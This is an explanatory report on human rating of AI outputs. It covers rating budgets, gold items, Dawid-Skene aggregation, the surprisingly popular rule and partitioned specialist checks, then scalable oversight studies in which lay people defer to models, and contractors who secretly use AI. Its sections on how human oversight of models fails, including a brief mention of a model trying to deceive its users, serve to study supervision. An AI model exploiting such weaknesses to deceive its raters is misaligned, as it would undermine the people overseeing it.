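| Toxic comments | 1 per item (2,500 in total) | 120 per item (1,000) |
| Chatbot safety | 1 per item (1,000) | 80 per item (500) |
| Offensive content, 21 countries | 2 per item (2,500) | 140 per item (1,000) |
| Job tweets, 5 labels | 1 per item (250) | 40 per item (250) |
| Job tweets, 12 labels | 100 per item (500) | 240 per item (250) |

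For matching the majority, one or two ratings per item were best in four of the five cases. Extra ratings can even make the models harder to tell apart, because each simulated model also answered several times per item, and taking its most common answer removed some of B's noise. *Building better AI benchmarks*, by two of the researchers, Korn and Welty (2026), therefore recommends more items for matching the majority and more raters for capturing the range of opinion. Its advice that projects often need more than ten raters applies mainly to the second goal.

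The right-hand column shouldn't be taken too literally. At 120 ratings per item, 1,000 ratings cover only eight comments, and at 240 per item, 250 ratings cover a single tweet. So few items can be enough in a simulation that adds the same amount of noise to every item. But a real model may do well on most prompts and fail badly on one kind, and a test of eight comments could easily miss that failure.

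Earlier studies also differ on whether to rate more items or collect more ratings per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating many documents once gave more stable rankings of systems than rating half as many twice. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that as many as 100 ratings per item could make results more reproducible on the same budget. The two studies had different aims, so both may be right.

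Those totals may also be too low, because the simulation treated every rating as coming from a new person. Real raters judge many items and tend to be harsh or lenient across all of them, so twenty ratings from one harsh person contain less information than twenty from different people. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, accounted for this by keeping together batches of toxic comments that the same people had rated. The total needed for matching the majority rose from 500 to 2,500.

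The later study also weakens the advice to use one rater per item when only the majority matters. On the chatbot safety data, matching the majority took 5,000 ratings and worked best with 40 per item, up from 1,000 ratings and one per item in the earlier study. The researchers had changed how they generated the ratings and added the noise, so the best number of ratings evidently depends on details of the simulation. They had not tested the original recommendations on newly collected ratings because their lab could not afford to.

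These simulations define the better model as the one that answers more like the raters, which is a more basic problem for content that raters can't readily evaluate. The definition is reasonable for offensiveness, where the aim is to measure people's opinions. But if lay raters judged answers about cardiology, a model that knew more than they did would count as the worse one.

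## How are raters checked when there is no answer key?

Raters can agree and still be wrong, and few projects can afford a specialist's answer for every item. Employers usually compromise by hiding a few items with known answers among the rest. Other methods estimate accuracy from the pattern of all the raters' answers, from raters' predictions of each other's answers, or from specialists who mark wrong answers without supplying the right ones.

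Many researchers report no checks. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), a review of papers that used people to evaluate long AI-written texts, found that only 22% described any procedure for ensuring quality, and 6% filtered out careless work. About 30% said how they settled disagreements, most often by majority vote. Some researchers may have run checks without reporting them.

### Hiding known answers in the work

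Project staff can make gold items by having two specialists answer each item separately and keeping the items on which they agree. They can also plant an error in a correct answer, such as a dose ten times too high. A third option, which takes almost no work, is to use something obviously wrong, such as a document on an unrelated subject.

*Un-Doubling Diffusion* (2025), a study of image generators, used gold items on a large scale. Crowd workers had to score at least 85% on an entry exam. Each task then had a 10% chance of being a gold item, so a worker who did the daily maximum of 200 tasks would see about 20. The project had around 2,000 gold images, so workers would seldom see the same one twice in a short time. This matters because a worker who recognizes the gold items can be careful on those and careless on everything else. The project blocked workers who got gold items wrong and temporarily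 blocked anyone who labelled an image in under a second.

Twenty gold items give only a rough measure of accuracy. The standard error, the typical distance between a rater's score and their true accuracy, is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the true accuracy and n is the number of items. For a rater who is 80% accurate, 20 items give a standard error of about 9 percentage points, and 100 items give 4. If the pass mark is 16 out of 20, this rater will fail 37% of the time, and a rater who is only 70% accurate will pass 24% of the time. Telling the two apart with reasonable confidence takes about 150 gold items each. The error is larger still if the project wants to know how well raters catch bad answers, because only some of the gold items are bad.

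Strict rules also encourage employers to use easy gold items. If a project blocked workers after one mistake, someone who gets 95% of gold items right would have only a 36% chance of lasting through 20 of them. To avoid losing good workers quickly, the employer would have to use gold items that almost nobody gets wrong, which are a poor test of how well workers do on difficult tasks.

The easiest check is an attention check, which tells raters which answer to select. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), annotators labelled German TikTok comments about immigrants. The researchers excluded one candidate who missed one of three attention checks and so fell below the 80% pass mark. They excluded another who passed the checks but hardly agreed with anyone on whether comments portrayed immigrants negatively, with an average kappa of 0.13. The remaining six got every attention check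 right in the main round, so the checks couldn't show which of them labelled the comments best.

Specialised projects also use easy checks. For *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) had 46 contractors, each with at least a bachelor's degree in the relevant subject, grade how useful documents were to someone searching for information. Some sets of documents included an off-topic one, and giving it any credit invalidated the contractor's whole review. This is a sensible way to catch people who aren't reading, but a chemistry graduate who misunderstands a chemistry paper can still pass by recognising that an article about football is off-topic.

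When raters choose the answer they prefer, there may be no right answer to check them against. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a large collection of such preferences. Every rater did ten training tasks, 9.4% of which were attention tests, or about one per rater. One test provides very little evidence about a rater, and the project removed raters only after they had failed several quality or performance checks. It removed more than 350 in all. It also asked for written reasons for 28% of the preferences in the main phase.

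Gold items for difficult work should be about as hard as the work itself. One source is specialists' spot checks of answers that lay raters have accepted. Any errors the specialists find have already fooled at least one rater, so they make better tests than an obviously misplaced document. The project should also add correct answers that look suspicious, because otherwise raters can pass by rejecting anything unusual.

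### Estimating accuracy without known answers

In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) proposed a way to estimate raters' error rates when nobody knows the right answers. They had patient records in mind, where several doctors might question the same patient and record different answers.

The simplest case is one where the raters' accuracy is already known. Suppose one rater is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time, whether the answer they are judging is correct or incorrect. Before anyone votes, the answer is equally likely to be correct or incorrect. The first rater then says it is incorrect, and the other two say it is correct.

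Suppose a rater with 90% accuracy rejects an answer and two raters with 60% accuracy accept it. If the answer is wrong, the chance of these three votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If it is right, the chance is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The first is four times as large, so the answer is wrong with probability 80%, assuming right and wrong answers were equally likely beforehand. Six raters with 60% accuracy would have to accept the answer to outweigh the more accurate rater's rejection.

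The result also depends on how common wrong answers are. If only 10% of answers are wrong, the probability that this one is wrong falls to about 31%.

The general formula is:

P(true label is k) ∝ πₖ × θ₁(k, y₁) × θ₂(k, y₂) × …

Here πₖ is the share of items whose true label is k, and θ₁(k, y₁) is the probability that the first rater gives the label y₁ when the true label is k. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the last step is to scale the results so that they add up to 1. Each rater has a separate error rate for each true label, so an acceptance from a rater who rejects many good answers but almost never accepts a bad one can be strong evidence that the answer is good.

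In practice, the error rates are unknown too. *DAiSEE* (2016), a collection of videos labelled for how engaged the people in them look, describes a loop that estimates them together with the labels:

1. Use everyone's labels to make a first guess at the correct label for each item.
2. Compare each rater with these guesses to estimate the rater's error rates.
3. Use the error rates to work out the most likely labels again.
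4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results settle.

The loop can use probabilities instead of firm guesses, as *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) explains. When the loop estimates the error rates, an answer that is 80% likely to be wrong counts as 0.8 of a wrong answer and 0.2 of a right one.

If raters make their errors independently, their votes alone can show who is accurate, because accurate raters agree with others more often. Suppose three such raters judge the same set of many answers, half of which are wrong. The first rater agrees with each of the others 58% of the time, while those two agree with each other 52% of the time. If all three are better than chance, and each is equally accurate on right and wrong answers, the first must be 90% accurate and the other two 60%.

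If the loop starts from the majority vote, its first estimates are 82%, 76% and 76%, and they move to the true values over many rounds. Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure". The final labels are right on 90% of these answers, compared with 79% for the majority vote.

Accuracies of 10%, 40% and 40% would fit the votes equally well if every label were reversed, so whoever uses the method has to assume that the raters are mostly trying to be right. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, note that the method can learn to reverse the answers of one person who is always wrong, but can't tell true answers from false ones if too many raters do this. The method gives no weight to a rater whose mix of answers is the same whatever the true label is.

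Passonneau and Carpenter used the method to identify which meaning a word had in each sentence, based on labels from up to 25 crowd workers per sentence. These labels cost less than half as much as labels from trained annotators. For most sentences, the method gave one meaning a high probability, even for words on which the trained annotators had often disagreed. The method assumes that raters err independently, so its probabilities are less reliable when raters tend to make the same mistakes.

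### When raters share an error

The method assumes that once the true label is known, one rater's answer doesn't help predict another's. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) calls this the key assumption. It is often false for content that raters can't readily evaluate.

Return to the earlier example of 100 answers, of which 50 are right and fluent, 40 are wrong but fluent, and 10 are visibly wrong. Two lay raters accept everything fluent, and a specialist makes no mistakes. The majority vote accepts all 90 fluent answers. The lay raters match the majority every time, so the loop gives them error rates of zero and stops immediately:

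| | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Each lay rater | 60% | 100% |
| Specialist | 100% | 60% |

The method gets the accuracies exactly backwards and gives each of the 40 wrong answers a 100% chance of being right. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) compares the method to "a popularity contest for labels", which fits this case.

Real errors are rarely so uniform, but the same thing happens to a lesser degree. Passonneau and Carpenter mention a project in which annotators marking names in text tended to miss the same hard ones, which increased their agreement on wrong labels.

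One extension, GLAD, tries to account for hard items. It estimates an ability α for each rater and an easiness β for each item:

P(rater is correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−αβ))

When β is close to zero, every rater is guessing. This describes a blurred photograph well, but not a fluently written false claim, which lay raters get wrong much more often than they would by guessing while a specialist still gets it right. A negative β doesn't describe such a claim either, because it would make the most able raters the most likely to be wrong.

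A few known answers can help a lot. Suppose the project establishes the truth for a random 20 of the 100 answers, of which 10 are right, 8 are wrong but fluent, and 2 are visibly wrong. It keeps these labels fixed while it runs the loop on the rest. The labels give the loop evidence that lay raters accept wrong answers and the specialist doesn't. After about 14 rounds, the estimated chance of being wrong is above 50% for each of the remaining 32 fluent errors, and it keeps rising.

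The reversal depends on the eight fluent errors. If every wrong answer among the known ones had been obviously wrong, the lay raters would have scored perfectly on the known answers and the original mistake would have remained.

### Answers that are more popular than expected

The Dawid–Skene method needs many items to estimate each rater's reliability. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a rule that works on a single question. Each person answers the question and predicts how others will answer. The rule selects the answer that gets more votes than people predicted, even if most people chose a different one.

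Their example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because it is a large, famous city in the state. A minority know that the capital is Harrisburg. The people who say yes expect nearly everyone to agree with them, while those who say no expect to be outnumbered. The average predicted share of yes votes is therefore higher than the actual share, which makes "no" the surprisingly popular answer. Weighting votes by confidence doesn't correct the majority's error, because the two groups were about equally confident.

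Suppose 70 of 100 raters accept an answer about a drug and predict that 90% of raters will accept it. The other 30 reject it because they know the usual dose, but they realise that most people won't notice the problem, so they predict 75% acceptance. The average prediction is 85.5%, and the rule rejects the answer because only 70% accepted it.

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices. It made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting overall, with 48% fewer on state capitals but only 14% fewer on general knowledge. Only the general knowledge study used workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. For most questions, their average prediction of how others would vote was close to an even split, which gave the rule little chance to overturn the majority. Raters who are paid per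 task may not put much thought into these predictions.

The art study shows how the rule can help specialists. Art professionals guessed the price range of works they didn't know. Because expensive works are rare, each professional sensibly leaned towards a low price. For a work worth $100,000, a typical professional had a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. The majority vote counted the same general knowledge about prices once for each person. The surprisingly popular rule lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from half to about a quarter.

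The rule can't supply knowledge that nobody on the panel has. If all 100 raters believe the wrong dose, they will accept the answer and expect everyone else to accept it too.

The rule can also favour a mistaken minority. Suppose the answer about the drug is right, but 20 raters reject it because of a myth. They predict 70% acceptance, while the other 80 have never heard of the myth and predict 95%. The average prediction is 90% but actual acceptance is 80%, so the rule rejects a correct answer. Prelec and colleagues prove that the rule gives the best answer for the available evidence, but only for ideal respondents. Such respondents know how people would vote if the answer were right and if it were wrong, which the 80 raters don't.

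### Specialists who only rule answers out

Sometimes no single person can identify the right answer, but several specialists can each rule out their own field. A cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient may still be confident that the problem isn't the heart. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) show how to measure an AI system's accuracy from such judgements.

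The method applies to multiple-choice questions in which each option belongs to a different specialist. For each question, the project picks one specialist at random and asks whether the option in their field is correct. A "yes" identifies the correct answer, while a "no" only rules out that option. With four options per question and specialists who make no mistakes, 1,000 questions will produce about 250 correct answers and 750 ruled-out options.

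The project then counts how often the AI system chose an option that a specialist had ruled out. With K options, the estimate is:

accuracy = 1 − (K − 1) × r

where r is the share of these questions on which the system chose the ruled-out option. The formula works because a system that answers wrongly has picked one of K − 1 wrong options, and the specialist is equally likely to have ruled out any of them. With four options, only a third of the system's errors will match the ruled-out option, so the project multiplies the matches by three. If the system chose the ruled-out option 10% of the time, it was wrong about 30% of the time and its accuracy is about 70%.

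The same calculation would work for a human rater who answers such questions, but it requires many questions. At 70% accuracy, 100 ruled-out options give a standard error of 9 points, compared with under 5 points for 100 full answers. The project would need about 386 ruled-out options to match the precision of 100 full answers, or about 7,100 if there were 16 options and the system were right only 20% of the time.

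The formula works only if the specialist is chosen at random. If specialists could instead rule out whichever option they found most obviously wrong, a system that is 70% accurate might choose the ruled-out option only 2% of the time, and the formula would give an accuracy of 94%. If they ruled out the most tempting wrong option and the system had chosen it 20% of the time, the formula would give 40%.

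The specialists must also be right. If they wrongly reject the correct option one time in ten but never accept a wrong one, a system that is 70% accurate will appear to be about 64% accurate. A specialist could also make the same mistake as the system and confirm its wrong option, which would then count as a success. Some cases belong to two fields, and a specialist may say "not mine" when they are only unsure.

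Yin and colleagues did not collect judgements from specialists in their experiments. They created the ruled-out options from existing answer keys, so their imaginary specialists never made a mistake. This lets them check the mathematics but not how well doctors or financial analysts would do. The table gives the estimated accuracy of GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, on three sets of exam-style questions, with the typical standard error of each estimate:

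| | General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | Medicine (MedQA) | Science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key for the whole set | 78.0% | 92.7% | 59.5% |
| Sample of full answers | 78.3% ± 2.4 | 92.9% ± 1.5 | 64.2% ± 4.4 |
| Same number of ruled-out options | 77.0% ± 8.0 | 92.7% ± 2.7 | 59.2% ± 9.4 |
| Full answers and more ruled-out options | 78.0% ± 1.8 | 91.9% ± 1.1 | 65.1% ± 3.3 |

The last row combines the two kinds of evidence and gives more weight to the more precise one. It has the smallest standard error in each column, as the theory predicts. It isn't always closest to the result from the whole answer key, because a small sample of questions can be unusually easy or hard.

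The researchers also tried the method on tasks that resemble the work of separate specialists. In one, the system had to identify which of 16 industries a Japanese company's financial report came from. Full answers gave an estimated accuracy of 19.4%. Ruled-out options alone gave 10.8%, but the standard error was about 16 points, so that estimate was almost useless. With 3,269 reports instead of 496, the estimates were 21.7% and 26.6%, and the second had a standard error of about 6 points. The method did better on a task that involved sorting medical abstracts by type of disease, where the estimates were 70.4% and 68.8%.

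Finally, they used ruled-out options to guide programs that search for better ways of combining AI models. The resulting systems did better than hand-designed ones on tests of science, mathematics and medical abstracts. For each search, they tried two versions of the score and reported whichever did better on the validation questions, so the results may slightly overstate how well the systems perform.

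A bigger limitation for most rating work is that essays and long reports don't come with a list of options. Yin and colleagues suggest that some open problems can still be divided up, as when engineers each confirm that a bug isn't in their part of a product. The method also only estimates how often a system is right overall. If a specialist rules out one of four options and the system chose a different one, that doesn't show whether the system's answer is safe to use.

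### Whether the judgement is the rater's own

All of these methods assume that the recorded answer is what the rater thinks. Cox reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (404 Media, September 2026) that contractors who review ChatGPT's answers had lost their jobs for secretly using AI to do the work. He spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which have more than 10,000 workers. One said "people are let go for it all the time". A handful of anonymous accounts isn't enough to tell how common the practice is, but an internal document confirms that reviewers were looking for it.

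The document told reviewers not to use AI detection tools because "they are not reliable". Reviewers also couldn't use AI themselves, even for grammar or translation. They were told to judge the overall pattern of a person's work and never to tell the person why they were suspicious, because that would make AI use easier to hide. The warning signs included repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and finishing very quickly.

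The frequent ChatGPT users in the earlier detection study recognized AI writing very well, but they judged whole articles. A contractor may write only two sentences of feedback, and one who just clicks on the better answer leaves no writing to examine.

Even fairly good reviewers may accuse many honest people. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 contractors use AI, and reviewers correctly suspect 80 of them but also suspect 10% of the other 900. They will suspect 170 people, of whom 90 didn't use AI. Accused contractors who aren't told the reason will find it hard to defend themselves.

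Mercor, which employed two of Cox's sources, replied that its contracts "strictly prohibit" using language models to complete projects. It said it invests heavily in detecting misuse and immediately removes people once it confirms they used AI for a task. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, OpenAI gave no detailed public reply in the 404 Media report.

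Secret AI use is especially hard to catch with the methods in this section. A language model will probably get the easy gold items right. Contractors who consult the same model will share its errors and agree with each other, so the Dawid–Skene method may rate them above a colleague who works honestly. Their answers might be more accurate than their own judgement, but an employer who uses those answers to test an LLM judge may be comparing one language model with another while believing that people supplied the standard. If raters use AI openly, as the next section discusses, the employer can at least record who used which tools.

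A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they sometimes chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. They doubted this made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating the same kind of material.

The harm depends on how many raters do this and how they do it. If raters normally pick the better of two answers 75% of the time, and a tenth of them start choosing at random, the overall figure falls to 72.5%. If that tenth always choose the worse answer, it falls to 67.5%. This is fairly easy to detect, unlike covert AI use. Someone who guesses on 20 two-option gold items has less than a 1% chance of getting at least 16 right, and someone who always picks the worse answer will fail nearly all of them, unless they recognize which items are gold.

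Honest raters can also produce poor judgements because of how employers organise the work. For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15. In the survey, 87% said they regularly got tasks they hadn't been adequately trained for. Among those whose tasks came with an estimated completion time, more than half felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. The median wage was $15 an hour, and only 30% said they were paid for time when no tasks were available.

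The organisations behind the survey also campaign for better working conditions, and workers with complaints may have been more willing to take part, so the percentages may not apply to all data workers. The survey recorded how workers felt about their training and deadlines but didn't measure how many errors resulted. When Google responded to criticism of its rule that Gemini raters shouldn't skip specialist prompts, it explained how it uses the ratings but didn't say whether raters have enough time or training.

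Time limits can make the other checks misleading. Suppose an answer cites four court cases that each take three minutes to look up, and the rater has eight minutes. Even a conscientious rater will leave some citations unchecked, and may therefore fail a gold item that contains a false one. The employer might conclude that this rater is careless and hire another, who will face the same limit. To test whether the time limit is the problem, the employer could give a random half of its raters twice as long on the same gold items. If they find many more errors than the other half, the employer should extend the limit before replacing anyone.

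## Can AI assistance help raters judge what they could not judge alone?

Some contractors secretly ask a chatbot what to answer, and many researchers would like to give raters AI help openly. Scalable oversight refers to methods intended to let people supervise AI systems on tasks they couldn't judge unaided. For example, a rater might question a model, read its critique of an answer, check sources it has found, or watch two models debate.

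If the model's answers are usually more accurate than the rater's, the rater can also do fairly well by accepting all of them. This takes no effort but catches none of the model's mistakes. Any method of assistance should therefore do better, but few of those tested so far have.

### A model between lay people and specialists

Researchers can only tell whether assistance works if somebody knows the right answers. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a test that meets this condition, called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of lay people and that of specialists. The lay people try to get reliable answers from the model without help from the specialists, who check the results at the end. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to make a language model give only sound medical advice, and clinicians then judge how well they did. The lay people are in the position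 everyone would be in with a model that knew more than any specialist, but in this test the specialists can still find their mistakes.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version of the test in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. They used existing answer keys in place of specialists, and participants could chat with the model but not retrain it. Some participants answered four-option exam questions from the MMLU collection. Others answered questions about short stories from the QuALITY collection. They had five minutes per question and about 5,000 words to read, so they needed the model to find the relevant passages.

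| | Exam questions | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best method of prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, voting by confidence | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Specialists or careful readers (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model beat both the model alone and people alone by a wide margin. On the exam questions, they learned to trust the model's facts more than its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. They asked it for definitions before asking for an answer. They also turned each option into a separate true-or-false question and reset the conversation between questions to check whether its answers were consistent. On the stories, they asked for a quotation and looked it up in the text.

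The study had only five participants per task. Bowman and colleagues excluded one person from each group who had done unusually well without help (84% on the exam questions and 89% on the stories), because the test requires people who know less than the model. This also removed the participants whom the model was least likely to help. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, which real raters wouldn't. This probably didn't teach them much, because their accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the work.

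Participants' confidence rose more than their accuracy. On the exam questions, average confidence rose from 54% without the model to 80% with it, while accuracy rose from 57% to 75%. When the group's vote had the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. Some participants accepted false claims because the model made them sound plausible.

### How much of the gain was deference?

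In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reexamined the transcripts of these conversations. On the exam questions, longer conversations ended in fewer correct answers, whereas one might expect more if cross-examining the model had produced the gain. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they got a question right and 5.6 when they got it wrong, and they did best when they sent none. The same pattern appeared in a replication with a stronger model, but not in the story questions.

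Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants often answered a question themselves if they knew the answer and accepted the model's answer if they didn't. As a rough calculation, if people guess among four options whenever they don't know, a score of 57.2% means they know about 43% of the answers. If they then copied the model on everything else, and it was right 57.2% of the time there too, they would score about 76%, close to the 75.4% that assisted participants scored.

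The match may be partly luck. The model probably does worse on questions that people can't answer, and people can't always tell which answers they know. Long conversations may also have gone badly because participants talked more about hard questions. But the calculation shows that a large gain is possible without anyone spotting the model's mistakes. This strategy stops helping once the model can correctly answer every question the rater can.

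The hit rate (H) and false-alarm rate (F) show what a rater needs to do better, if rejecting one of the model's wrong answers counts as a hit and rejecting a right one counts as a false alarm. For questions with two options, where rejecting one answer means choosing the other, and a model that is right with probability m:

accuracy = m(1 − F) + (1 − m)H

The rater beats deference only if H is more than m / (1 − m) times F. Suppose a rater wrongly rejects 5% of the model's right answers:

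| Accuracy of the model | Wrong answers the rater must catch to match it |
|---|---|
| 75% | 15% |
| 90% | 45% |
| 95% | 95% |
| 99% | Impossible |

Overall accuracy isn't always the right goal. A hospital might accept a few needless rejections to catch one fatal dose, and deferring to a model that was trying to deceive its users would be disastrous. But if raters are no more accurate on average than they would be by deferring to the model, they aren't improving the labels that a developer trains on.

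In a preliminary experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 192 online workers two-option questions they probably could not answer alone. The workers talked to GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and were given tips for questioning it that Bowman's participants had found useful. Their answers were 69% accurate, while the model's own answers were 75% accurate. A second group, which also read the model's arguments for both options before the conversation, reached 73%.

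The extended version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (2025), looks more closely at 72 conversations in which workers ended up right although the model's original answer had been wrong. In 20, the model gave the right answer this time. In 40, workers caught it in a contradiction or pieced together the answer from several replies. Some people can evidently question a model well, but the method depends on the model contradicting itself, so it won't work on a model that consistently gives the same wrong answer.

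### Twenty minutes of research

For their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues wanted more committed participants who could check the model's claims elsewhere. They recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom and gave each 48 two-option questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery, and Lojban, an invented language. Specialists wrote or adapted them so that nobody could find the answers by searching for the exact wording.

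Participants first estimated how likely each option was to be correct. They then read an answer and explanation by GPT-4, having been warned that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". It was right on 75% of the questions. After revising their estimates, participants researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final estimate. They weren't allowed to use other AI systems and had to record their screens, which would have made it harder to hide the kind of AI use described in the previous section.

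Half of the participants also got research guidance from GPT-4. In one question, participants had to choose the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." GPT-4 chose the sentence with *klaku*, which it translated as "cry", over the one with *krixa*, which it translated as "scream". Its guidance suggested looking up both words first, then checking the grammar of the rest of the sentence. Trainers can teach lay raters similar procedures, but those are fixed, whereas GPT-4 wrote a new one for every question.

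The guidance didn't help:

| | Average accuracy | Spread between people (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting every GPT-4 answer | 75% | None |
| GPT-4's answer and online research | 74% | 4 points |
| GPT-4's answer, guidance and online research | 73% | 6 points |
| Online research only (10 people) | 73% | 12 points |

The difference between the two main groups could easily be due to chance. At 20 minutes per question, the 106 participants did about 1,700 hours of research. On average, they would have scored slightly higher if they had accepted every answer.

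The last row comes from a small extra group that was not randomly assigned. Two of its ten members scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, and another two scored only 50% and 58%. One possible reason is that seeing an AI answer raises the scores of weak researchers and lowers those of strong ones. Ten people are too few to be sure, but an employer could test this cheaply by hiding the AI's answer from a random half of its best raters.

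Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answers after doing their research, even when the answers were wrong. Automation bias and confirmation bias may both be involved. Automation bias is the tendency to assume a machine is right and pay too little attention to evidence against it. Confirmation bias is the wider tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. One participant, whose confidence in a wrong answer had risen, explained, "There [was] no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI."

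This reasoning isn't always a mistake. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and the rater's research would expose 30% of wrong answers but never cast doubt on a right one. If the rater finds no problem, the chance that the answer is right rises to 81%. If the research would expose only 5% of wrong answers, the chance rises to 76%. A lay person who reads about evidence law for 20 minutes may catch a share of wrong answers much closer to 5% than 30%, but feel as if they would catch 30%. So some increase in confidence in wrong answers is reasonable, and we can't tell from the experiment exactly how much of the increase was bias.

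Participants could partly tell GPT-4's right answers from its wrong ones, since their confidence rose less when it was wrong. The guidance made them slightly worse at this. People who received it moved less towards GPT-4's right answers than the other group did, and just as far towards its wrong ones.

Poor guidance was one likely reason. For the 12 questions GPT-4 had got wrong, specialists thought that only 39% of its suggestions would help a lay person find the right answer. Even among the suggestions it had marked as high priority, they thought only 55% would help. A model that gets a question wrong may also be wrong about what someone should check. The suggestions may also have distracted participants from better ideas of their own.

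Pay may have mattered too. In the first wave of 67 people, those with guidance did significantly worse than those without (72% against 74%). In the second wave of 39 people, who got a $15 bonus for each correct answer on 45 of the questions, those with and without guidance did about equally well (75% and 74%), but the instructions also differed between the waves. The bonus didn't stop people from becoming more confident in wrong answers.

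Recchia and colleagues warn that their results apply to simple forms of assistance and two-option questions, and are limited evidence about scalable oversight in general. Participants may have varied in how hard they tried. The bias might be weaker with specialists as judges, on easier questions, or in a longer debate. Still, raters in ordinary work often know or can guess the model's position before they start, because they are judging its answer.

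### Critiques that point to a fault

The guidance in the experiment showed people where to look but not what was wrong, whereas a critique identifies a particular fault. In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write critiques, which helped people find flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. A specific criticism is often easier to check than a whole answer. For example, a lay rater may not notice that a dose is ten times too high, but can look up the usual dose once a critique flags it.

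In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, tested CriticGPT, a model that looks for bugs in code. According to a summary by Jain and colleagues in their work on human-AI complementarity, CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than it did alone. Jain and colleagues also mention a trade-off between finding more real bugs and inventing more false ones.

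False criticisms matter most when raters can't check them. Suppose 10 of 100 answers are wrong, and a critic objects to 9 of the wrong answers and 18 of the 90 right ones. A rater who can check the objections can review just those 27 answers and catch 9 of the 10 errors. But a rater who believes every objection will reject 18 good answers and judge 81 of the 100 correctly, fewer than the 90 they would get right by accepting every answer.

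A rater can also reject a bad answer for the wrong reason. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) contains correct and flawed solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, with specialists' notes on the flaws. A judge has to say whether a solution is flawed and find the error. Some programming items include an argument that correctly calls a program faulty but misidentifies the fault. On an ordinary test, which scores only the verdict, a rater who accepts this argument gets full credit, even though the same reasoning might lead them to reject a good program. Projects that use AI critiques should therefore ask raters which fault they found and include some false critiques among the gold items.

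### Dividing the work, and showing evidence without a verdict

One of the clearer improvements over deferring to the AI comes from the study in which Jain and colleagues had online workers check sentences written by Gemini. The researchers also built an AI fact-checker that searches the web, selects quotations and gives a verdict. Its verdicts were right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the workers' majority vote.

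The researchers divided the sentences between the AI and the workers. They ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that gave the same verdict. When confidence was above 62%, they accepted the AI's verdict, and otherwise they used the workers' vote. Of the 1,918 sentences, 280 went to the workers. On these, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the workers 71.3%, so the division raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

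The method works only because the AI was less accurate when it was less confident, and because people didn't find those sentences equally difficult. It also doesn't catch the AI's confident mistakes. Judging from the figures, about 125 of the other 1,638 sentences had the wrong verdict, and no person would have looked at them. A project would need to send raters or specialists a random sample of these sentences too. The researchers also chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences on which they measured the result, so the method might do slightly worse on new ones.

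They then tested nine ways of helping workers with the difficult sentences. Before the results were available, Bridgers (2024) gave a talk, *Scalable Oversight*, describing the two errors they wanted to avoid. Raters can trust an assistant too much and do worse than they would alone when it is wrong, or trust it too little and reject good advice.

Workers who saw everything, including the AI's reasoning and verdict, were 84–86% accurate when the verdict was right. But when it was wrong, they did significantly worse than workers without help, so overall they gained little. The best method was to show only the search results and selected quotations. Workers who saw these were 79.3% accurate on sentences the AI had judged correctly, compared with 71.3% for workers without help. On sentences the AI had judged incorrectly, they were 64.0% accurate, compared with 61.5% for workers without help,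 a difference that may be due to chance.

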